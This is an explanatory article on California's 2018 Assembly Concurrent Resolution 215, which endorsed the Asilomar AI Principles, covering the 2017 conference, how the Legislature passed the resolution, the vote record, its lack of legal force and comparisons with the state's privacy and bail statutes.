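# California's 2018 legislative resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles

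## The Asilomar principles and how the California Legislature states an opinion

In 2018, the California Legislature declared its support for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 short statements on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence, in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215). The official summary at the head of *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018) calls the statements "guiding values" for AI and for related public policy. They cover matters that legislators deal with every year, such as privacy, as well as existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

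The principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, held at Asilomar on the California coast in January 2017. Kevin Kiley, a member of the Assembly, then put the Legislature's endorsement into a concurrent resolution, one of several kinds of measure California legislators can use. A concurrent resolution does not make law.

### The Future of Life Institute and the 2017 conference

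FLI was founded in 2014. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), its founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and the physicists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Blue and Hogan, who are critics of FLI, say it promotes longtermism, the view that people today should protect the inhabitants of the distant future, chiefly by preventing catastrophes now. FLI says it works to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks.

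Asilomar was the Future of Life Institute's second large meeting on AI. The first took place in Puerto Rico in 2015, and two open letters followed, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. The letters eventually drew tens of thousands of supporters, according to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories of the beneficial AI letter, including all three co-founders of DeepMind.

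The conference page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), gives the full programme for the second meeting. FLI first held a two-day workshop for researchers who had received its grants. The main conference ran from the evening of January 5 to midday on January 8. One day covered economics and automation, the next human-level AI and superintelligence, and the last morning law, policy and ethics. The conference's funders were Elon Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, a research centre.

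Conn names a little over 150 people who attended. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell from academic AI research (LeCun also worked for Facebook), Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. FLI also invited people from outside computing, including the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Jason Matheny of a US intelligence research agency. No California legislator is on the list. Blue and Hogan put attendance at more than 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with FLI's list. They may have confused attendance with the number of people who later signed the principles.

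The venue recalled an earlier effort by scientists to set conditions on their own research. In 1974 a group of biologists under Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on conditions for resuming the work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded. FLI's principles had no such quick route into official rules through a funding agency, and would have official standing only if some public body chose to take them up.

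### How the participants drafted and approved the list

*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) is the Future of Life Institute's own account of how the principles were drafted. The organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how society should manage the technology. They condensed this list into a set of principles by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the principles heavily in response.

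At Asilomar, small breakout groups worked through the revised list and wrote detailed comments. They produced some new principles, better versions of old ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers therefore surveyed all attendees to measure support for each version of each principle. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

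The 90% threshold is demanding, but if all of the 150 or so attendees answered, about 15 could have rejected any given principle without removing it, and not necessarily the same 15 each time. FLI's account doesn't say how many answered or list the proposals that failed. FLI also chose whom to invite. The threshold is good evidence of agreement among attendees, but much weaker evidence of agreement among AI researchers in general.

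Signing was a separate, voluntary step. In *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, Grebey quotes an early version of the Future of Life Institute's explanation, in which the organisers called the principles "by no means comprehensive" and open to differing interpretations. In its newsletter, the institute said it hoped the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

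The published list, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has three headings:

- **Research Issues** (principles 1 to 5) covers the aims and funding of AI research, contact between researchers and policy-makers, and cooperation between teams that might otherwise race one another and neglect safety.
- **Ethics and Values** (6 to 18) is the longest group. It covers safety, explanations when a system causes harm, the responsibility of designers, privacy, the sharing of economic gains, human control, and an arms race in autonomous weapons.
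- **Longer-term Issues** (19 to 23) covers how capable AI might become, catastrophic and existential risks, systems that improve or copy themselves, and superintelligence.

People who agreed on a principle's wording did not always agree on why it mattered. For example, the Future of Life Institute published comments from two signatories on principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the text but disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. A legislator could likewise support the list without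 deciding which of them was right.

### Who had signed by early 2018

Signatures came in quickly at first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 by January 31, 2017. Grebey, writing in the same early period, reported 892 AI or robotics researchers and 1,445 others. The California Legislature stated in ACR 215 that more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed as of March 2018. An undated Future of Life Institute tally lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, so the total in early 2018 was probably around 3,500. It had passed 3,800 by the end of August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

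Anyone could sign on FLI's website, and about two thirds of the people in the undated tally were not AI or robotics researchers. The list owed its reputation more to its prominent signatories than to the total number. They included Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, Bengio and Russell. Kiley cited such signatories in 2018, telling Techwire, a news service on government technology, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed.

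Blue and Hogan object to both the text of the principles and the way FLI produced it. They find many of the principles vague. Principle 3, for example, asks for "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, but FLI did not define "healthy", and Blue and Hogan doubt that policy-makers should be expected to fit in harmoniously with industry at all. They also argue that an invitation-only meeting lets the people who build a technology, and who may profit from it, set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. The complaint about vagueness seems fair, and FLI had conceded part of it from the start. The complaint about process is directly relevant to California, whose elected legislature endorsed the principles in ACR 215 only after FLI and its guests had settled the wording.

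### The kinds of measure

California's Legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. It can pass bills, constitutional amendments and three types of resolution. The table draws on official definitions from the Assembly's *Glossary*, the Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* and the *Glossary* of the Legislative Counsel, whose office drafts measures for both houses. It also draws on Capitol Weekly's *In the weeds*, a guide by the lobbyist and law teacher Chris Micheli.

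| Measure | Who votes | Governor's part | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Both houses, by majority; two-thirds for urgent measures and most spending | Signs it, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned | Making, changing or repealing a statute |
| Constitutional amendment | Both houses, by two-thirds; then the state's voters, by majority | None | Changing the state constitution |
| Joint resolution | Both houses, by majority | None | Giving Congress the Legislature's opinion on a federal matter |
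| Concurrent resolution | Both houses, by majority | None | The Legislature's internal business; stating a position; commemorations |
| House or Senate resolution | One house, by majority | None | That house's own rules, committees and opinions |

A majority is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, and two-thirds is 54 and 27. The Legislature can enact a statute only through a bill. Two-thirds of each house can override the governor's veto of a bill.

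The California Legislature very commonly uses concurrent resolutions to request action or state its position on an issue, as the State Assembly's definition under "Resolution" says. Other official definitions are slightly misleading because they emphasise internal business. The California Legislative Counsel says these measures "usually involve the internal business of the Legislature", and another Assembly entry gives the example of adopting the Joint Rules, which govern how the two houses work together. Legislators also use them to create joint committees and honour former members. Micheli (2024), in *How Often Does the Legislature Express Its Opinion?*, finds that the vast majority of resolutions of all types simply express an opinion or designate something, such as a women's health month. ACR 215 took the same form as ordinary resolutions such as ACR 80 of 2019, in which the Legislature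 recognised a week in May as Infrastructure Week and urged Californians to join in with "appropriate events and commemorations".

A resolution is also quicker to pass than a bill. Normally, neither house may act on a bill until the 31st day after it is in print, but resolutions have no waiting period or deadlines, as Capitol Weekly explains. After both houses approve a concurrent resolution, staff proofread the final text and file it directly with the California Secretary of State, who gives it a chapter number. The resolution takes effect on filing. New statutes also get chapter numbers, but resolutions are numbered in a separate series, in which ACR 215 is Chapter 206.

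Resolutions hardly vary in layout. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*, also by Micheli, describes a title that begins "Relative to", a summary that is usually one sentence long, "Whereas" paragraphs (recitals) that give reasons, and then one or more "Resolved" paragraphs (operative clauses) in which the Legislature acts. In the last "Resolved" paragraph, the Legislature usually directs a clerk to send out copies. Copies of a joint resolution go to the president, the vice president, congressional leaders and California's members of Congress. Copies of an Assembly concurrent resolution usually go only to its author, "for appropriate distribution", so that legislator largely determines whether anyone outside the Legislature receives one.

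### Author, coauthor and sponsor

The legislator who introduces a measure is called its "author" in California and its "sponsor" in the US Congress and many other states. A coauthor is a member of either house who adds their name with the author's agreement, usually to show support. A principal coauthor is a coauthor whom the author singles out to share the credit.

The California State Assembly uses "sponsor" differently, to mean the legislator, private individual or group that developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage. The sponsor is often an outside organisation, which has to find a legislator willing to be the author because only legislators can introduce measures. An author who acts on his or her own idea can also be the sponsor. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the measure, which sometimes names the main groups for and against it.

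National databases tend to use congressional vocabulary for every state. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), an entry in one such database, lists 73 names under "Bill Sponsors" and labels legislators among them as coauthors. In California, a coauthor is a legislator who has only added their name in support, so the heading doesn't show that any of the 73 devised the resolution, or whether an outside group asked for it.

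## How the resolution was proposed and passed, March to September 2018

On March 6, 2018, a month before ACR 215 was in print, the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and its Select Committee on Emerging Technologies and Innovation held a joint hearing on artificial intelligence. Ed Chau, a Democrat, chaired both committees. In a press release that appears on the Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's site as *Assembly Committees Convenes First Informational Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he called the hearing the Assembly's first on the subject. Kevin Kiley, who later introduced ACR 215, was the privacy committee's Republican vice-chair.

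### The hearing of March 6

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a background paper for members, *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They observed that academics and technology companies had led the discussion of AI, and argued that government needed to understand the technology better. Their working definition of AI was computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making decisions. They took it from a January hearing of the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state agency that reviews how California's government operates.

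The staff then set out questions for the committees to explore:

- What is AI used for now, and what might it be used for in five or ten years?
- Would its harms fall more heavily on some job sectors, races, genders, classes or regions?
- Could existing common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions) stretch to cover the legal problems AI would raise?
- How should the state prepare workers, schools, businesses and patients, and does education need to continue through a person's working life?
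- How could California avoid hindering innovation and still protect people from "unemployment, bias, and loss of privacy"?

The last question is fairly representative of the whole paper. Its main example of harm was the software some courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, which critics said could reinforce existing biases. Its examples of benefit included University of Southern California projects on HIV prevention among homeless young people and on wildlife conservation. Staff mentioned more advanced AI only briefly. They referred to the "robot apocalypse" as something from the cinema, and in a footnote they defined artificial general intelligence (software with a humanlike ability to adapt to different tasks) as something that did not yet exist. They did not mention the Asilomar principles, existential risk or superintelligence.

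The witness list had the same emphasis. The committee's agenda of the same title names 12 people. They include a Teamsters official, a state security officer, executives from Adobe and the delivery company Postmates, a civil liberties lawyer and a representative of California's police chiefs, but nobody from the Future of Life Institute.

Ulloa (2018) reported the main disagreement in the Los Angeles Times article *Artificial intelligence can transform industries, but California lawmakers are worried about privacy*. The Adobe and Postmates representatives urged legislators not to rush into privacy regulation. Samantha Corbin, speaking for two privacy organisations, replied that existing law left unprotected much of the intimate data that companies gather over a person's lifetime. The police chiefs' representative expected that officers would one day use AI to predict violent or criminal behaviour.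 Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California warned that without better transparency laws the public would not know what such systems collected or whether their predictions were accurate.

This hearing may not have been the origin of ACR 215, although Kiley introduced the resolution 30 days later and its count of signatories is dated March 2018. The hearing gave members reasons to think about employment law, privacy and police software, but no obvious reason to take a position on superintelligence. Neither Chau's press release nor Ulloa's article mentions the principles.

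### Kiley's reasons

Kiley, from Granite Bay near Sacramento, had entered the Assembly after the 2016 election. In a Techwire interview, reported in Nick-Kearney's *Kiley*, he said the Legislature had looked at AI only in "a fairly limited and narrow way". He expected advances in the coming years to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area".

This belief helps to explain why he chose a resolution. A bill has to change particular laws, and Kiley complained that legislators were taking AI one narrow piece at a time. He told Techwire that the principles call for dialogue with legislators, and that he was using the resolution to begin it and to "put some of these issues on people's radar". A year later, in an analysis of one of his bills, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2019) quoted him as calling ACR 215 "only the first step", and he did not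 present it as a substitute for legislation. A resolution was also easier to pass, although Kiley did not give that as a reason.

In the interview he said he wanted AI to be safe, consistent with human values and as beneficial as possible to people in general. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published after the final vote, he added that the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence on either occasion, though he may well have taken the principles on those subjects seriously.

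### What the Future of Life Institute did

The institute supported the resolution and very probably testified for it. Whether it asked Kiley to introduce the measure is unclear.

Nick-Kearney named two organisations that had backed the resolution by then: the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that researches the safety of advanced AI. Strictly, the article says that they backed the principles, which the Future of Life Institute had itself produced. Kiley's office expected support from other organisations and from industry leaders. When the Future of Life Institute celebrated the result in August, it listed many prominent people who had endorsed the principles, but no company or other organisation that had campaigned for the resolution.

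Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's work on AI policy, testified on its behalf at a State Senate committee hearing in Sacramento in August 2018 (Kumar, 2018, *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*). Kumar did not say which measure the hearing concerned. It could have been another bill, but ACR 215 is by far the most likely, because it came before the Senate Judiciary Committee on August 14 and its adoption was the newsletter's lead story.

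Most of the resolution's text came from the institute and its conference guests, because the California Legislature reproduced all 23 principles in it. The rest consists of six recitals and two short operative clauses. The institute may have helped with these, for example by providing the number of signatories, but neither it nor Kiley said so in their 2018 accounts.

It is unclear whose idea the resolution was. In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute said that Kiley "led the effort", and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre thanked him for "leading the charge". The institute did not call itself the sponsor. Advocacy groups are often glad to say they sponsored a successful resolution, but an endorsement looks more impressive when legislators seem to have reached it unprompted, so the omission is only weak evidence that the institute was not the sponsor. Committee staff described Kiley's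 2019 AI bill as "author-sponsored", which makes it more plausible that he also acted on his own initiative in 2018, though that bill was a different measure. Overall, Kiley seems more likely to have led the effort himself than to have carried the resolution at the institute's request, but neither has explained how he first came across the principles.

### The votes

The dates and votes below come from the action history in *CA ACR215*, an entry in LegiScan's national database of legislation. The lengths of the discussions come from Digital Democracy, the news organisation CalMatters' database of California legislative hearings.

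| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5 | Kiley introduces ACR 215 | None | None |
| April 30 | Assembly refers it to the privacy committee | None | None |
| June 19 | Privacy committee approves it | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
| June 25 | Assembly adopts it | No tally | 6 minutes |
| June 26 | Senate sends it to its Rules Committee | None | None |
| July 3 | Senate re-refers it to the Judiciary Committee | None | None |
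| August 14 | Judiciary Committee approves it | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| August 30 | Senate adopts it | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
| September 7 | Staff file it with the Secretary of State | None | None |

The resolution passed with its original wording, including the principles on superintelligence and autonomous weapons. Plural Policy lists an introduced version, an enrolled version (the final text after both houses have approved it) and a chaptered version, but no amended version.

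Kiley had an advantage in the first committee because he was its vice-chair. Ten members, including Kiley and Chau, voted for the resolution on June 19. Seven were Democrats and three were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*.

No tally exists for the Assembly's decision on June 25. The Assembly almost certainly adopted the resolution by voice vote, which was not unusual. LegiPlex, another legislative database, shows the Assembly adopting a different resolution on the same day, also without a tally. Techwire later reported that both houses had passed ACR 215 unanimously. The roll call confirms this for the Senate. It is also a reasonable description of the Assembly vote, since the long list of coauthors makes serious dissent unlikely.

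The longest discussion took place in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Open States' *Vote on ACR 215* records five senators in favour: the Democrats Hannah-Beth Jackson, Bill Monning and Bob Wieckowski, and the Republicans John Moorlach and Joel Anderson. Two Democrats, Robert Hertzberg and Henry Stern, did not vote. These figures may not distinguish abstention from absence, so they do not establish that either senator opposed the resolution. At least one of them voted for it on August 30, when only one of the 40 senators did not vote. Hertzberg also wrote a bill that year on the disclosure of bots, so he had an interest in regulating automated systems.

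Moorlach presented the resolution on the Senate floor. In Techwire after the November election, Kiley named Moorlach, Monning and Jackson as senators who had been receptive to the principles and "would make good partners" for further work (*Kiley*, 2018). All three had voted for the resolution in the Judiciary Committee. Kiley's comments are the clearest sign that some senators engaged with the subject, though he did not say which principles had interested them.

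Neither Techwire nor the Future of Life Institute reported any doubts from members or any organisation opposed to the measure, but both relied heavily on Kiley or other supporters. Members may have asked sceptical questions before the unanimous vote, and it would be surprising if nobody did during the Judiciary Committee's 31 minutes of discussion.

### The 73 authors

ACR 215 had one author, Kiley, and 72 coauthors. All 73 were members of the 80-seat Assembly. No senator coauthored it, although senators could coauthor this type of resolution, as two did that summer for one on plant-based diets.

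Databases can misdescribe this group because they update legislators' details. LegiScan labels five of the 73 as senators: Anna Caballero, Brian Dahle, Susan Eggman, Monique Limón and Melissa Melendez. All five moved to the Senate after the Assembly adopted ACR 215. LegiScan also counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent, Chad Mayes. Open States' *Vote on ACR 257* shows that Mayes was still a Republican at a committee vote four days before the Assembly adopted ACR 215. Brian Maienschein, whom LegiScan lists as a Democrat, was also a Republican at the time. The group therefore had 51 Democrats and 22 Republicans in 2018.

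The coauthors included the Assembly's Speaker, Anthony Rendon, and everyone on the two committees that had held the March hearing except Steven Choi, a Republican on the select committee. Choi and the six other members who stayed off the list did not necessarily object to the resolution. Members can support a measure without coauthoring it, and some may have missed the opportunity.

Many of the 72 coauthors probably added their names at the last moment. The Assembly revised the list of coauthors on June 25, the day it adopted the resolution, and did the same for the other resolution it adopted that day without a tally. If many did join late, the number of coauthors is a poor measure of how many people worked on ACR 215 or had followed it since April. Joining took very little effort and committed a member only to the statement of support that the house was about to make.

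### How much the unanimity means

The Senate's vote on ACR 215 was quite ordinary, although the Future of Life Institute called the endorsement "historic". LegiPlex lists 39–0 Senate votes on August 30 for both ACR 215 and ACR 279, a resolution on plant-based diets. ACR 279 encouraged Californians to eat more healthy plant-based food, according to the California Assembly Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Agenda* (2018). It had passed the Assembly by 80–0 three days earlier. A unanimous vote for a concurrent resolution is poor evidence that its subject was a priority for the people voting.

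ACR 215 also gave members little to oppose. The California Legislature marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee, as is usual for a measure with no significant cost to the state. It imposed no duty on any company, so a technology firm that disliked a particular principle had little reason to spend money fighting it. The members' other technology work was harder. Of the 119 measures that went to the Assembly's privacy committee over the two-year session, fewer than half became law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019). Its contents list includes a resolution for Global Accessibility Awareness Day but not ACR 215. This may have been an oversight, but staff seem unlikely to have overlooked a measure they regarded as one of the committee's major achievements.

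But the unanimity has some meaning, because legislators do sometimes vote against resolutions that have no legal force. Another concurrent resolution that year passed the Assembly by 46–6 and the Senate by 29–4, according to LegiPlex. No senator voted against ACR 215, though a group who regarded talk of existential risk as absurd, or as a distraction from jobs and privacy, could have done so with little consequence. ACR 215 also went through a policy committee in each house, whereas the plant-based diets resolution went only through the two Rules Committees. Members had about 50 minutes of committee discussion in which to raise objections.

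Most likely, legislators in both parties found the principles acceptable, and a few, including Kiley and perhaps the three senators he named, were actively interested. The votes don't show how many legislators had read principle 23, on superintelligence, or had a view on whether anyone would ever build it.

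## What the resolution says and what it committed the state to

ACR 215 mentions existential risk and superintelligence only in its fifth recital, where the Legislature copied out the principles. The title, the official summary and the first four recitals mention neither. The Legislature expressed its support and told a clerk to send copies of the resolution to Kiley, but it did not commit the state to act on the principles.

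### The recitals

The California Legislature began the resolution by citing AI's progress over the previous decade in fields including image and speech recognition, translation, automated trading and self-driving vehicles. It then predicted that AI would "disrupt" healthcare, law, finance, manufacturing and education in the coming decades. In the more hopeful third recital, it stated that AI could greatly improve people's lives, so long as its development ensures "security, reliability, and consonance with human values". This condition is the closest the Legislature came to discussing danger in its own words, and it did not describe what might go wrong.

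In the fourth recital, the Legislature described the participants in the Asilomar conference as AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers. The list is accurate but omits the company executives who also attended.

In the sixth recital, which follows the principles, the Legislature counted all of the 1,200 or more researchers who had endorsed them among "the world's leading AI researchers". The Future of Life Institute calls them only AI and robotics researchers, and since anyone could sign online, it's unlikely that all of them were leaders in the field. The exaggeration had no legal consequences, because recitals only give the reasons for a resolution.

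### How the text compares with the published list

The Legislature reproduced all 23 principles almost exactly. It added a comma to principle 12 and put "Section I", "Section II" and "Section III" before the three headings. It left out the short introduction in which FLI promised "amazing opportunities" if the principles guided AI's development. The first three recitals serve much the same purpose in more sober language.

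Copying the text so closely had some odd results. Under principle 19, "we" should avoid certain assumptions. At Asilomar, "we" presumably meant the participants or people in general, but in the resolution it could also mean the Legislature. Principle 2 includes a list of research questions, so the Legislature also supported funding research into what "legal and ethical status" AI should have.

The first 18 principles, in paraphrase, are:

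| No. | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | Researchers should aim to create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| 2 | Research Funding | Investors in AI should also fund research on keeping it beneficial |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | AI researchers and policy-makers should have constructive exchanges |
| 4 | Research Culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust each other and be open |
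| 5 | Race Avoidance | Teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| 6 | Safety | Systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, and verifiably so where feasible |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | An autonomous system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit |
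| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders of advanced AI share responsibility for the moral implications of its use and misuse |
| 10 | Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that reliably match human values |
| 11 | Human Values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | People should have a right to access, manage and control the data they generate |
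| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | Applying AI to personal data must not unreasonably reduce people's liberty |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible |
| 15 | Shared Prosperity | All humanity should share in the wealth that AI creates |
| 16 | Human Control | Humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Those who control highly advanced AI should improve social and civic processes, not subvert them |
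| 18 | AI Arms Race | Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |

Most of the principles use "should", and only principles 13 (on liberty), 21 (on catastrophic risks) and 22 (on self-improving systems) use "must". Some of the firmest language therefore covers the subjects that were least familiar to a state legislature. But the Legislature supported all 23 principles as "guiding values", without ranking them or explaining what to do if two conflict.

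### Principles 19 to 23

**Capability caution (19)** is advice not to make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts disagree about how capable it will become. The advice is one-sided, because it doesn't cover the opposite assumption that AI will soon be able to do everything, and it isn't a prediction. For legislators, it is mainly a reason not to write laws that will work only if AI stays roughly as capable as it is today.

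According to **Importance (20)**, advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", a much larger claim than that it could transform the economy. The principle calls for care and resources in proportion to that change. To follow it literally, a state would have to estimate how large the change might be and then decide how much to spend preparing for it.

**Risks (21)** requires that the dangers of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, which does damage on an enormous scale, but could not recover from an existential catastrophe, such as extinction.

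How much effort the principle requires depends on the meaning of "expected". In decision theory, the expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, so even a legislator who thought extinction very improbable would have reason to make a large effort to prevent it. In ordinary speech, "expected" often means "likely", and on that reading the same legislator could do very little. The principle does not specify which meaning applies, and it gives no probabilities.

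**Recursive self-improvement (22)** is a process in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, with each version better at making further improvements. The worry is that the system's abilities could grow faster than people could check them. The principle also covers systems that copy themselves, which could quickly multiply. Both kinds of system "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". *Move over Asimov*, a New Atlas news article on the list, presented these measures as a way to prevent a "doomsday scenario".

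Principle 22 doesn't ban such systems or specify any of the measures. It also applies only to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves. Read literally, it leaves out a system that starts copying itself when nobody intended it to.

**Common good (23)** would allow superintelligence to be developed only in line with widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of everyone "rather than one state or organization". It does not require anyone to show that superintelligence would be safe, although principles 6, 21 and 22 partly address safety. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute took a stricter position, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

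It is unclear whether any US state had adopted similar language before. The Future of Life Institute did not say in its announcement that California's endorsement was the first.

### Legal force

Under Article IV of the California Constitution, the Legislature can make law only by statute, and can enact a statute only by bill. ACR 215 was a concurrent resolution, not a bill. The two houses handle concurrent resolutions much like bills, but the Legislature's Joint Rules for 2019–20 (*SCR1*) specify that these resolutions "may not be deemed bills" under the relevant section of the constitution. The rules for 2023–24 use the same wording.

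The California Supreme Court explained in *American Federation of Labor v. Eu* (1984) that a statute declares law, whereas a resolution can simply express the views of the body that passes it. The court quoted Massachusetts judges who had written in 1928 that a law "implies command and not entreaty". The case concerned an initiative, a measure that citizens put on the ballot by petition. It would have required the Legislature to apply to Congress for a constitutional convention on balancing the federal budget, and legislators who refused would have lost their pay. The court removed it from the ballot, partly because voters can use an initiative only to pass statutes or amend the state constitution, and this one would have produced a resolution.

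The court also held that the substance of a measure matters more than its label. In 1915 it had allowed a referendum on a "resolution" of Richmond's city council. The council had accepted a gift of land and money on condition that the city build a new city hall on the site, which in effect chose the location and committed public funds. ACR 215 contains no such decision. In *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. Padilla* (2016), the court held that legislatures have an inherent power to issue resolutions, but that these lack the binding force of law.

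A few concurrent resolutions have legal effects because the constitution provides for them. *Does a Legislative Resolution Prevail Over a Statute?* (Micheli, 2022) gives the example of closed legislative sessions. The Legislature can set the rules for these by statute or by a concurrent resolution with a two-thirds vote, and if the two conflict, the later one prevails. The Legislature can also remove a member of the state's Fish and Game Commission by resolution. No such provision applies to a resolution on AI.

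ACR 215 does not require AI developers to do anything, including follow the 23 principles, and the same wording would not have done so in a bill. In the first operative clause, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles. The second gives the Chief Clerk of the Assembly the usual instruction to send copies to the author, and the resolution assigns no other tasks. It does not create an agency or give an existing one new powers, and it sets no budget, deadline or penalty.

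In ACR 215, the Legislature did not promise to use the principles. By contrast, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2023) described a different resolution, on a federal list of AI principles, as one that "commits the Legislature to examining and implementing" them. That commitment would also be hard to enforce, but it is a statement about what legislators will do. After ACR 215, members could still vote for a bill that contradicted every principle. A state commission later called one of the principles state policy, which is reasonable only if "policy" means an official preference.

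### The Future of Life Institute's announcement

On August 31, 2018, the day after the Senate vote, the Future of Life Institute announced that "the State of California unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the principles. A reader could easily take this to mean California had passed a law.

"Legislation" can loosely mean anything a legislature passes, but most people use it to mean statutes. "The State of California" is also too broad, because the governor and the state's agencies played no part. The institute was more careful in the rest of the announcement, where it called the measure a resolution, named the Legislature as the body that had endorsed the principles, and acknowledged that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". It seems to have been celebrating rather than trying to deceive anyone, but someone who read only the first sentence would have been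 misled.

### Two principles beside two statutes

That summer the legislature also passed binding laws on two subjects the principles cover. On June 28, three days after the Assembly adopted ACR 215, the governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), which created the California Consumer Privacy Act. Its subject is close to that of principle 12. On August 28, two days before the Senate adopted the resolution, the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018). It would have replaced money bail with a system based on risk assessments, which raised the issue in principle 8.

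The table shows some of the questions that the statutes settled and the two principles left open.

| Question | Consumer Privacy Act (compare principle 12) | SB 10 (compare principle 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Certain businesses | Courts, pretrial assessment services and the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts |
| What must they do? | On request, disclose the personal information they hold, delete it or stop selling it | Use assessment tools that research shows to be accurate and reliable, and that minimise bias |
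| How quickly? | Disclose within 45 days, with one extension of 45 days | Review most low- and medium-risk cases within 24 hours of booking, with an extension of up to 12 hours |
| What are the exceptions? | Nine grounds for refusing to delete information, including security and free speech | A list of offences and circumstances that rule out early release by assessment staff |
| Who checks? | The Attorney General; consumers can also sue over certain data breaches | The Judicial Council, which collects data from courts and reports every two years |
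| When does it start? | January 1, 2020 | October 1, 2019 |

The Consumer Privacy Act is far more precise than principle 12, but narrower. The principle gives "people" a right over "the data they generate", whoever holds it, while the act covers only some businesses. One test for coverage, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Sweeping New Data Privacy Law*, is whether a business gets at least half of its annual revenue from selling consumers' personal information. Principle 12 also refers to managing and controlling data, which could include deciding whether a company may analyse it with AI. The act gave consumers no separate right to prevent such analysis, although they could ask the company to delete the data.

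Principle 12 does not appear to have influenced the act. In its findings, the Legislature cited the right to privacy that voters had added to the state constitution in 1972 and Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data, but did not mention AI. The act was also conditional on the withdrawal of a ballot initiative, which suggests that legislators had a more immediate reason to pass it.

SB 10 is a more interesting comparison because its standard differs in kind from principle 8's. Under SB 10, staff would use an assessment tool to estimate whether an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, and then class the person as low, medium or high risk. They could release most low-risk people without a judge's review.

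Principle 8 applies to "any involvement by an autonomous system in judicial decision-making", and it is unclear whether that covers SB 10. Some assessment tools are little more than a scoring form that an official fills in, and assessment staff, not judges, would have decided whether to release low-risk people. The Legislature avoided this uncertainty in SB 10 by defining a "validated risk assessment tool" and requiring staff to use one.

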